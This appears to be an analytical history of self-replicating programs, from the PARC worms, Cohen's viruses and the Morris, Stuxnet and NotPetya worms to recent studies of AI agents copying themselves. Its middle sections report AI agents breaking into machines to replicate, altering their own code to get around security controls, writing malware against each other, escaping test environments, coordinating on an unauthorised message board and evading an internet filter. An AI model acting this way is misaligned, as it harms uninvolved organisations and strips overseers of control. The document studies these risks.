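In the early 1970s B. Thomas, of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a program that moved from machine to machine on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. R. Tomlinson wrote a version that sometimes left copies behind, and a program called Reaper then searched the network for copies of Creeper and logged them out. Shoch and Hupp pieced this history together from participants' accounts and warned that it might not be fully accurate.

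PARC had more than 100 Altos, early personal computers, on one local network. At night most of them only tested their own memory, and Shoch and Hupp thought of them as a single large computer without a program to run. Shoch's more immediate reason, according to Michael Hiltzik's *Computer Viruses Can Be Healthy for Innovation* in the Los Angeles Times, was that he needed about 100 Altos to send data at the same moment for his doctoral research on network traffic and did not want to load the test program into each by hand.

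A PARC worm consisted of segments, each a copy of the program on its own machine. Every segment held the number of machines that the worm should occupy and a list of the other segments, and it regularly sent them all a status report. If one segment stopped reporting for long enough, the others removed it from their lists and assigned one segment to replace it. That segment went through the network addresses in order until it found an idle machine, then sent it a request to restart and load the worm's program over the network. A worm of *n* segments therefore sent n × (n − 1) messages in each round, which is 12 for four segments and 9,900 for 100. Many worms had only three or four segments.

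Shoch and Hupp also built limits into their worms. No program could force an Alto to restart over the network, so a worm could occupy only machines whose software accepted a request to restart, and a user who wanted a machine back restarted it. The worms contained no code for writing to a local disk, because a colleague might have left a disk in the drive, and writing on it would have been "a profoundly antisocial act".

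The simplest worm did nothing but keep itself running. Its segments shut themselves down at random intervals so that Shoch and Hupp could test how the worm replaced them. Another put a cartoon on every screen in the morning, and a third kept a list of wake-up calls and telephoned people at the right time, even if one of its machines had failed. A worm could also divide the drawing of an animated film among many machines. The largest tests checked network connections between as many as 120 Altos. Afterwards, all the machines had to reload their normal program from the same server, and simultaneous requests could overwhelm it, so each machine waited a random time before sending its request.

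The accident began with a small worm that Shoch and Hupp left running one night to exercise the mechanism. Hiltzik dates it to 1978, while other histories put the PARC worms in 1979. In the morning they found that dozens of Altos had crashed. If anyone restarted one, it ran its memory test briefly, loaded the worm and crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that every new segment crashed as it started. The surviving segments, which were programmed to keep the worm at a fixed size, therefore never gained the replacement they needed and kept trying, crashing one machine after another across the network.

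Shoch and Hupp could not tell which machines still held working segments, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. But they had worried that something like this could happen, without a clear idea of what might go wrong, and had written an emergency stop into the worm. They stopped every segment by sending a message across the network from a separate program. People then had to restart the crashed machines in person, because a crashed Alto could not receive anything over the network.

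The worm failed the tests of intent and scope, since a program meant for a few machines spread to about 100, although it never left PARC's network. It passed the test of stopping, since recovery took only restarts, largely because the worm could not access anybody's disk. It ran for most of a night before researchers arriving for work noticed. Even then, Hiltzik writes, nobody was alarmed at first, because Altos often crashed for no reason.

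The stop message worked because one network connected all the machines and because every working segment still contained the code to respond to it. The second condition held partly by luck, since the message would have had no effect if the corruption had damaged the code for stopping instead of the code for starting. On the much larger Internet of 1988, an attempt to recall the Morris worm failed.

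### Why the worms grew

Shoch and Hupp never fully understood the unstable growth, but they identified several conditions that could cause it. Sometimes machine A could send to machine B but could not receive from it. The segment on B then counted the worm as complete, while the segment on A counted B as lost and recruited a replacement. A badly tuned worm could also replace a working segment after a single lost message. If the designers made the worm less sensitive, it replaced lost segments too slowly, and some worms shrank until no segments were left.

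A broken connection could also multiply a worm. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and somebody unplugs the device that joins the cable's two halves. Each segment stops receiving reports from the other and starts a replacement on another machine, so there are now two worms of two segments each. When somebody plugs the device back in, four machines are running a worm meant for two. As in a metastable failure, the problem continues after the fault that caused it is repaired.

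Most of the remedies added information or checks. Segments exchanged more data about the state of the worm, and a segment that kept having trouble receiving reports shut itself down on the assumption that it was the cause. Shoch and Hupp also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could automatically shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past a set limit. It also kept a log, which helped them work out later what had gone wrong. After this test period the worms ran without trouble until somebody deliberately stopped them. Several ran for weeks, and one ran for more than a month.

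The worm watcher was the bigger improvement in control, because the stop message was useful only once a person had noticed the problem, and nobody had been awake to do so. But Shoch and Hupp could build the watcher because they had written the worm, knew what size it should be and could monitor the whole network. A defender facing a stranger's worm on the Internet has none of these advantages.

### Cohen's viruses

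Fred Cohen's 1987 paper proves that no detector can recognise every virus, and it also reports experiments. In November 1983 Cohen took eight hours to write a virus for a computer running Unix, to demonstrate at a security seminar. Within a week he had permission to test it. He hid it in a program that displayed the system's files as a diagram, and offered the program to the other users on an electronic bulletin board.

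Cohen ran five trials and gained full control of the system within an hour in each. The average time was under 30 minutes, and the fastest was under five. The virus infected even the programs of users who knew that a test was under way. He started every infection by hand, kept a record of each and cleaned the files afterwards, so the trials passed all four tests of control. They showed that a virus can spread through an ordinary shared computer within an hour, but not that people would lose control of the virus.

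When Cohen announced the results, the administrators banned further security experiments on the system, including ones that might have helped track viruses. He and others also wrote prototypes for tests on three other kinds of computer, in 6, 20 and 30 hours, but after months of negotiation the administrators refused permission for the tests.

In July 1984 Cohen got permission to experiment for two weeks on a computer designed to protect military secrets. His virus made its first infection after 18 hours of work, and after 26 hours he demonstrated it to about ten people, including administrators and security officers. The virus could pass from users with low clearance to users with high clearance, because the system's rules stopped secrets from flowing down but still let highly cleared users run programs written by people with less clearance.

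Laboratory evidence is limited because researchers can test a self-copying program only on machines whose owners agree, and owners have good reasons to refuse. Cohen's results come from a handful of computers whose administrators gave permission. People who wanted to know how viruses behaved on other systems mostly had to learn from the ones that criminals and pranksters released.

### Whether an AI model can copy itself

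Recent experiments concern a different kind of self-copying program, the AI agent, which is a language model that can take actions on computers through tools, over many steps. To copy itself, an agent needs its weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) and another computer powerful enough to run them. It then has to start the model there and connect it to tools. The Code Red worm was a few kilobytes long, whereas the weights of even a small language model take up gigabytes.

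The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, breaks this ability into separate skills and measures each one. "RepliBench", a 2025 paper by Sid Black and colleagues, introduced the institute's benchmark of the same name, whose 86 tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 of the 20 when given the hardest version of each.

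Later models did better. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds these gains only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer reports that AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get into new computers and keep their access.

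Success on separate tasks is also weak evidence that an agent can complete the whole sequence. If copying takes four steps and an agent manages each 60% of the time, it completes all four only about 13% of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that agents based on two open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, could already copy themselves. The agent using Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of trials and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 90%. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan group tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves. This ability increased with the model's general capability.

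OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged that their own models posed minimal risk of self-replication, and the Fudan group says it followed the same evaluation procedure. The group counted a second running copy as success, and its agents did not have to break into anyone's computer to make one. Ignoring theft of the weights is reasonable for an open-weight model, since anyone can download them, but the trials left out most of what AISI had found difficult. The 2024 study also reports that agents could copy themselves to avoid a shutdown, which is evidence that they are able to do so but not that they tend to do so unprompted.

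### Copying by breaking in

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added a break-in to the self-copying task in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. An agent had to find a weakness in a web application, use it to get into the computer running the application, and start a working copy of a model there with the same instructions.

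Open-weight models copied themselves. The commercial models cannot reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead.

| Model running the agent | Successful attempts | Model it installed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 5% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | Qwen |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | itself |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% | itself |

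The rise from 5% to 81% took about a year. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives the figure for Opus 4. The smaller Qwen model's result is perhaps more important for control, because that model ran on a single graphics processor and no company can withdraw it.

A successful copy could attack the next computer, so Palisade's chain could in principle continue without people. It would grow only if R, the average number of new infections per infected machine, were above one. If each copy attacked one vulnerable computer once, with an 81% success rate, R would be 0.81 and the worm would die out. With two such targets per copy, R would be 1.62 and the worm would spread. With four targets per copy, a 33% success rate would be enough. The number of vulnerable computers within reach therefore matters as much as the agent's skill, but the experiment could not measure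 it because Palisade had deliberately made every target vulnerable.

Palisade also told the agents to replicate, so it tested whether they could do so, not whether they would choose to. Its public simulator, which extrapolates the results to the outside world, assumes that agents would be as effective there as they were against the prepared targets. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about models spreading by themselves.

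In their June 2026 preprint, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, mainly at the University of Toronto, tested a complete worm on a whole network. They set up 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's network, with Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and released a worm driven by an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human involvement after the start.

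On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. It went through about five generations of copies in a typical run and seven in the longest. It grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of about 38 hours, compared with 23 minutes for Code Red.

The worm analysed each machine separately instead of using a fixed list of flaws. In the experiments it used three weaknesses first published after the model's training ended, by reading the public warnings about them. Guan and colleagues argue that patching, which has been enough to interrupt earlier worms, would close only one of the routes open to a worm like theirs. Cohen's evolving viruses posed the same problem in theory.

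Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the worm found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases and then copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits, so only about 37% of full attacks worked. The worm still reached 62% of the machines, probably because it had a week to keep trying.

The network was also easy to attack, because every machine had at least one known weakness and none ran software that would detect or resist an attack. Guan and colleagues call this density of weak machines artificial, since in a real company they are scattered among well-protected ones. But they also deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm, which an attacker would include. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can find its way through varied machines unaided, but it tells us little about how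 far the model would get against people trying to stop it.

Guan and colleagues also claim that their worm has no single point of failure, because if people disable some of its machines, the others keep running and reinfect the ones that have been cleaned. That is true only while a machine able to run the model survives. Most of the infected devices could not run it and sent their requests to the few with graphics processors. If defenders found and isolated all of those few, the other copies would have no model to direct them.

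The researchers' control of the worm depended on how they had set up the laboratory. They had not told the worm to alter its own code, but on several occasions it did so after a failed attempt, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine it was on. They had put every barrier outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach it. Filters blocked outgoing traffic by default, a stored collection of software packages stood in for the Internet, and another safeguard prevented the worm from accidentally running anywhere else. The worm passed the test of scope but would probably have failed it without these barriers. The result on intent was mixed because the worm had altered its code. Stopping and recovery were easy because the researchers owned all 33 machines and the machines were virtual.

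### Small models on household devices

Anthropic's researchers tested how close worms are to running their models on cheap devices, which would leave defenders with no small group of powerful machines to isolate. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded on 12 October that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They wrote that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

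Researchers tested the parts of the self-copying process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) set up the software needed to run a model on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a second experiment, in which a model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on a new host. The 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours.

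In the third experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether an agent could spread across eight connected, simulated Android devices, each with a deliberately unsecured connection. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of 744 billion parameters, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2, which takes up more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other open-weight model they tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

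So all the models that could manage the whole process were far too big to fit on the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect smaller models to catch up soon. They projected that models of up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their historical rate. They measured improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many general tests, so the projection assumes that general ability carries over to this task. It also assumes that real devices are as open as the simulated ones.

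Copies may also improve without new models. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation when each generation could read its predecessors' notes.

To estimate how large such a worm could become, Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand Android television boxes. At 15 boxes per copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies. Their combined computing power would equal that of only about 40 Nvidia H100 chips, data-centre processors from a few years ago. The researchers called their estimate rough, since it rests on one type of device and one botnet, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Varun Chandrasekaran,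 a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the findings matched similar work but that nobody had independently verified them.

Tom's Hardware objected that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work by agents, even at 28 hours per device. The arithmetic is correct but misleading, because the copies work at the same time. Starting from one device, 21 doublings would pass two million, which would take about nine weeks if the number doubled every three days. Another objection, that such a large fleet would have so little computing power, is harder to answer.

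Slow growth would give defenders much more time. With a doubling time of three days, an infected device infects another about once every 4.3 days at first, so the worm would die out if people cleaned or disconnected each device sooner than that on average. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, the corresponding limit for Code Red was about 20 minutes. People would have time to react, but getting owners to act at all would be difficult, because hardly anybody inspects a television box. If devices stayed infected for three months, each would infect about 21 others, and defenders would have to block about 95% of contacts.

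Unlike Kimwolf, a replicator of the kind Zhou and Freeman describe might have no operator, which would put it outside anyone's control.

### Agents that left their tests

In most of these experiments, people asked for the copying. When AISI published its trends report in late 2025, it had no evidence that models had tried to copy themselves spontaneously. An experiment from August 2026 complicates that finding. *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes agents that researchers told to translate the same software into different programming languages on one virtual machine. None of the agents knew about the others. Their changes conflicted, and within four hours they had written self-copying malware to attack one another. They also disabled user accounts and stopped each other's processes.

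The programs copied themselves but the models did not, so this case differs from RepliBench. The researchers had asked for a translation, so the result was still clearly not what they intended. The virtual machine contained the damage.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment where the company was measuring how well they could hack. From 11 to 13 July they attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

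METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. AFP writes that the agents were apparently looking for the test's answers, but METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them. On either account, they were pursuing a good result in a way their makers had not intended, which is close to what Wiener feared from a machine given an imitation of the purpose people really had.

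The agents failed the tests of intent and scope. The dates also count against OpenAI on the test of stopping. The company under attack made the incident public three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days after that, so OpenAI cannot have ended the attack by knowingly calling them off. Once it knew, it could still act against the agents because, unlike a worm at large, they ran on its own computers. Recovery is harder to assess from outside, because rebuilding a company's servers does not take back the information an intruder has read.

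On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that two Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. One of the models published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without Internet access. But the test environment was connected to the Internet because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

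OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, while Anthropic's models did not need one. Whether Anthropic's models failed the test of intent depends on how their task is described. They attacked the kind of target they had been told to attack, but the instructions were wrong about where the targets were. Scope failed completely because of human error. Both companies were testing models without the extra safeguards they put on public versions, to measure what the underlying models could do, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often released products would behave this way.

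The earliest of Anthropic's incidents went undisclosed for at least three months. Anthropic could stop its own evaluations, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) it said it had halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks. It had less control over the package, because anyone who had installed it was running it on a computer Anthropic did not own. In that respect, a small part of the incident resembled a worm.

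By October, Digital Trends was referring to a series of incidents in which models had got into private and government websites. The Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) describes the government cases more cautiously, as probing, and links them to OpenAI's decision that month to pause training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributes the pause to a different incident. On 20 September an agent in a training run evaded a filter meant to keep it off the Internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This time the operator found the breach itself, stopped the run and reported the incident within five days.

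## Case reports: the Morris worm, Stuxnet and NotPetya

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. Within hours, copies were running on machines that belonged to universities, laboratories and military sites across the United States. Unlike OpenAI with its agents, Morris did not own the machines that ran the worm.

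### What Morris was trying to do

The fullest official account of Morris's aims is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld his conviction. The court found that Morris wanted to show how weak network security was by exploiting flaws he had discovered. He meant the worm to spread across the country without drawing attention, so he designed it to use little computing time. It could enter a machine through errors in two common programs, through lists of machines allowed to connect to one another without a password, or by guessing passwords. Morris released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell.

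Several copies of the worm on one machine would slow it down, and its owner might then find them, so each arriving copy checked whether the machine already had one. If it did, the new copy was meant to leave. An administrator could defeat this check by writing a program that always reported an existing copy, which would keep the worm from settling there. Morris therefore programmed the worm to ignore one in seven of these reports and stay anyway. He also relied on people shutting down their computers every week or two, which would remove any copies that had built up.

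On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause a loss as well as to get into the machines. The court disagreed, so his conviction does not establish what he intended beyond the break-ins. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford noted that Morris had never publicly explained his motives. Spafford found no code meant to damage machines, although Morris could easily have added some, and no code to stop the worm from spreading.

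### Why one in seven was too many

According to the court, Morris underestimated how often a machine would be asked whether it already had the worm. If an infected machine receives *n* more visits, about *n*/7 extra copies stay. Seven visits between two restarts would add about one copy, which nobody would notice. But Spafford records that a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempts between midnight and 7.30 a.m. from Cornell machines alone, through just one of the worm's routes. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 extra copies would have been running by 7.30.

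The problem would only have been delayed if the worm had more rarely ignored a "yes" when it asked whether a machine already had a copy running. A machine visited 30 times an hour receives 7,200 visits in ten days, so even if the worm had ignored one "yes" in seventy, about 100 extra copies would have built up before a restart.

Morris could hardly have worked out the number of visits in advance, because it depended on how well the worm was spreading. Donn Seeley, a computer scientist at the University of Utah who studied a reconstruction of the code, explains in *A Tour of the Worm* that a new copy did not inherit its parent's list of infected machines. It therefore tried to infect the parent's machine again, along with the machines of the parent's other offspring.

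The check itself also worked badly. The court describes a worm that ignored every seventh "yes", but in the reconstructed code one new copy in seven skipped the check and so never had to quit because of it. When one of the other copies found another copy running, a random draw determined which of the two had to quit. The loser still guessed many passwords before it quit. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, adds that the check often failed if several copies arrived within seconds of each other or if the machine was slow to respond. Copies kept running when their check failed this way. A machine that the worm had already slowed down therefore kept more of the new copies, which slowed it further. Similar feedback loops sustain the metastable failures of online services.

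This happened quickly in Seeley's own department. The load on its main computer, the average number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 in the evening. It was 5 about half an hour after the worm arrived and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine reached its limit of 100 running processes, and nobody could use it. Jeff Forys, an administrator, killed the copies, but within about 20 minutes the load was 27, and he shut the machine down. Half an hour later, with the machine running again, the load was 37, although Forys was killing copies continuously.

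Spafford thought the main cause of the overloads was probably the one-in-seven rule, which Morris had added to keep other people from blocking his worm. The worms at Xerox PARC had carried a stop message, but Morris tried to make his worm hard to stop and kept no way to stop it himself.

### The message that arrived two days late

Morris soon realised that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected and contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3.34 a.m. Eastern time on 3 November, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists, with three steps that would keep the worm out. One step closed a flaw in "finger", a program for looking up other users. Eichin and Rochlis believed that nobody fighting the worm had yet identified that flaw.

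The court found that the message arrived too late because the network route was clogged. Seeley writes, more specifically, that the operators of a relay computer on the route had shut it down to fight the worm. Eichin and Rochlis write that the relay delayed the message by 20 hours, but in the delivery record they print, the message reached the relay at 3.47 a.m. on 3 November and the next computer at 2.23 a.m. on 5 November, almost 47 hours later. The record is the better evidence because each computer stamped the time automatically. By the time the message got through, administrators had removed the worm from most sites.

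By 5 a.m. on 3 November, less than 12 hours after the worm's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked out interim steps against it without Morris's help. The steps were a first patch for the mail program and advice to rename the compiler, which the worm needed to build itself on each new machine. That afternoon, administrators at Purdue University found that the worm was reinfecting machines with the patched mail program by another route. According to Spafford, people at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the mail patch was not enough, but had not publicised it.

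By about 9 p.m. the Purdue group had a simpler way to keep the worm from installing itself. The worm used a temporary file with a particular name, so an administrator could block it by creating a folder with that name in the same place. Berkeley published patches for the flaws in both programs the same evening.

Distributing these remedies was harder, because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, including some that normally passed on other people's mail. A warning that Spafford sent at 8.18 a.m. on 3 November did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. Eichin and Rochlis called cutting off mail a "serious" mistake. The worm could survive on a machine without mail because it had other ways in, and sites further along the route lost their warnings too.

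They agreed, however, that disconnecting completely was easy and very effective at stopping the worm. Isolation also cuts people off from the useful things others share, as Cohen had warned, and in November 1988 those included the fix for the worm. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected throughout and were able to exchange their findings.

No organisation was in charge of the response. According to Spafford, a meeting of experts on 8 November concluded that informal contacts among Unix specialists were almost the only reason the worm had been stopped so quickly. After another break-in that month, the Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team to coordinate future responses. Network monitors recorded infection attempts until early December, and some sites were still offline more than three weeks after the release.

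The damage was easy to undo because the worm had not deleted or changed any files. Its victims mainly lost computing time and staff time, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Computer experts told the GAO that with slight changes the worm could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. The quick recovery was therefore partly due to what Morris chose to leave out, which makes it weaker evidence of how well administrators would have coped with a destructive worm.

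### Where the 10% figure came from

Accounts of the worm often say that it infected 10% of the Internet, or 6,000 computers. The number came from a television interview on the evening of 3 November, in which two MIT officials told a Boston station that the Internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis, whose colleagues gave the interview, called the infection rate "a pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied the 10% to the whole Internet, and many wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

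The GAO found no official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. It also pointed out that other sites may not have had the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. The worm could run only on two makes of computer with certain versions of Unix, so the share varied widely. At SRI, a research institute in California, administrators shut down more than 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attacks but had no susceptible machines.

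A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers, or roughly 2% to 5% of the network. That survey may have missed sites that were still offline. Spafford later cited estimates of 3,000 to 6,000. The evidence supports a total between 1,000 and 6,000, with most of the computers infected within a day, but not a precise share of the network. Comparisons with later worms that use the 10% figure rely on a guess about one university.

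The cost estimates are no better. The same Harvard researcher put the total loss at between $100,000 and $10 million, but two government laboratories alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, which together exceed the lower figure.

### Stuxnet and its missing operator

Stuxnet cost far more to develop than the Morris worm. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it in June 2010 while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. The worm targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Journalists and researchers generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it.

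The computers that programmed the plant's control equipment had no connection to the Internet, so Stuxnet's makers could not give it orders once it was inside. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in the security company Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, concluded that the makers had therefore built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm. It spread through USB drives and local networks until it reached a computer used to program Siemens industrial controllers. Its payload activated only if the controllers ran at least 33 motor drives from either of two manufacturers at frequencies between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then occasionally changed the frequency, to 1,410 hertz at one point and 2 hertz at another, before returning it to 1,064 hertz, and hid the changes from the plant's staff.

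The makers thus set the conditions for the attack months in advance, which fits Samuel's rule. But if they had changed their minds or described the target wrongly, they could not have corrected a copy running on an isolated computer.

Stuxnet's makers kept some control over copies elsewhere. An infected machine with Internet access contacted two addresses disguised as football websites, through which the makers could send it new code. Copies on the same local network also passed newer versions to one another. In July 2010 Symantec redirected traffic for those addresses to its own server, a setup security researchers call a sinkhole. The makers could then no longer send code through the addresses, and Symantec could count the infected machines that contacted its server.

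The makers had also limited the worm's spread by having it delete itself from a USB drive after infecting three computers from it, and stop spreading after 24 June 2012. The three-computer limit slowed the worm but could not contain it. If each infected computer passed the worm to one drive and each drive infected three more computers, R would be three, and ten initial infections would grow to a total of about 98,000 after eight rounds. The limit also did not apply when the worm spread through local networks.

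The end date was the more reliable way to stop the worm because it required no network connection or human decision. But it worked only if the computer's clock was right. It also came three years after the first attack and two years after the worm was discovered.

### Whether Stuxnet escaped from Natanz

Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by 29 September 2010, in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran. The count excluded computers that never connected to the Internet, which included the worm's intended targets. Symantec stopped seeing new infections from Iran on 22 August, probably because somebody there had blocked traffic to the two addresses the worm contacted. Iran's true share was therefore probably higher.

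*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article based on interviews with unnamed American, European and Israeli officials, gives the best-known explanation for this spread. It reports that the worm was never supposed to leave Natanz. According to the officials, a programming error in the summer of 2010 let a new version spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left the plant and connected the computer to the Internet, the worm began copying itself around the world. Some of the Americans blamed a change made by the Israelis. President Obama asked whether to shut the operation down, and decided to continue it.

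Stuxnet's logs are evidence of a different route. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through and the time of each infection. Symantec collected 3,280 samples, whose logs covered about 12,000 infections, and traced all of them to ten initial infections in five organisations, each with a presence in Iran. The first happened in June 2009, 12 hours after the makers finished building that version. Kaspersky Lab's *Stuxnet: Zero Victims* (2014) identified the five as Iranian companies, mostly suppliers of industrial control systems. The makers had apparently infected firms that might carry the worm into Natanz, and it spread from those firms to others.

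These logs are much stronger evidence than the recollections of unnamed officials, since the worm wrote them automatically at the time. They show that Stuxnet was already spreading outside the plant a year before the supposed escape. The worm also could not search the Internet for victims, so the engineer's connection could not have had the effect Sanger describes. The logs can't rule out that a copy left Natanz, because Symantec had only the samples people sent in. Sanger's officials may also have accurately described their surprise when the worm turned up around the world, but the programming error is not needed to explain the spread.

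Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, argued in *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (2013) that the makers had foreseen and accepted the worm's spread to uninvolved computers. He inferred this because infected machines reported their names and addresses to the makers' servers. These reports could show where the plant's contractors worked, and might even have revealed secret nuclear sites. Symantec's researchers had found an earlier version, in circulation by 2007, that spread only through the project files engineers use to program the controllers. The makers later added many more ways of spreading, apparently choosing to reach more machines even though they would have less control over where the worm went.

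Langner's reading fits the evidence better than an accident does, but it remains an inference about motives. The limits on USB drives and dates suggest that the makers also wanted to restrict the spread. They probably accepted a good deal of it but got more than they wanted, since the spread led to the worm's discovery.

Stuxnet's payload stayed much closer to its makers' intentions than its spread did. The American oil company Chevron later said the worm had infected its network without doing any damage. The effect at Natanz was modest. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international inspectors' reports to argue that the worm probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran replaced them, and Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found that the plant's enrichment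 capacity grew during the period of the attacks.

### NotPetya and the Ukrainian accounting program

NotPetya had no comparable restriction on where it did damage. On 27 June 2017, the day before a national holiday in Ukraine, it began encrypting the disks of computers in Ukrainian banks, ministries, power companies and shops. Like Petya, the criminal program it resembled, it demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim. But researchers at Kaspersky found that the code on the victim's screen, which the attackers would have needed to identify the right decryption key, was random. Paying could not have recovered the data, so most researchers concluded that the ransom demand disguised an attack meant to destroy it.

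The attackers had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used to file taxes. Anton Cherepanov (2017) of the security company ESET reported in *Analysis of TeleBots' Cunning Backdoor* that the attackers had hidden code in at least three of the program's updates since April, which gave them access to every customer who installed those updates. NotPetya then spread inside each customer's network, partly through flaws in Windows that Microsoft had patched in March. It also took passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to enter others, so a single unpatched computer could lead to the loss of many patched ones.

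NotPetya reached firms worldwide through company networks, not by searching the Internet at random. A multinational's office in Ukraine was often connected to its headquarters and its offices in other countries. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (Wired, 2018) reconstructs one such case. A finance executive at the Danish shipping company Maersk had asked for M.E.Doc on one computer in Odesa. Infecting that computer was enough to bring down Maersk's computers around the world, including those that ran many of its port terminals. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries.

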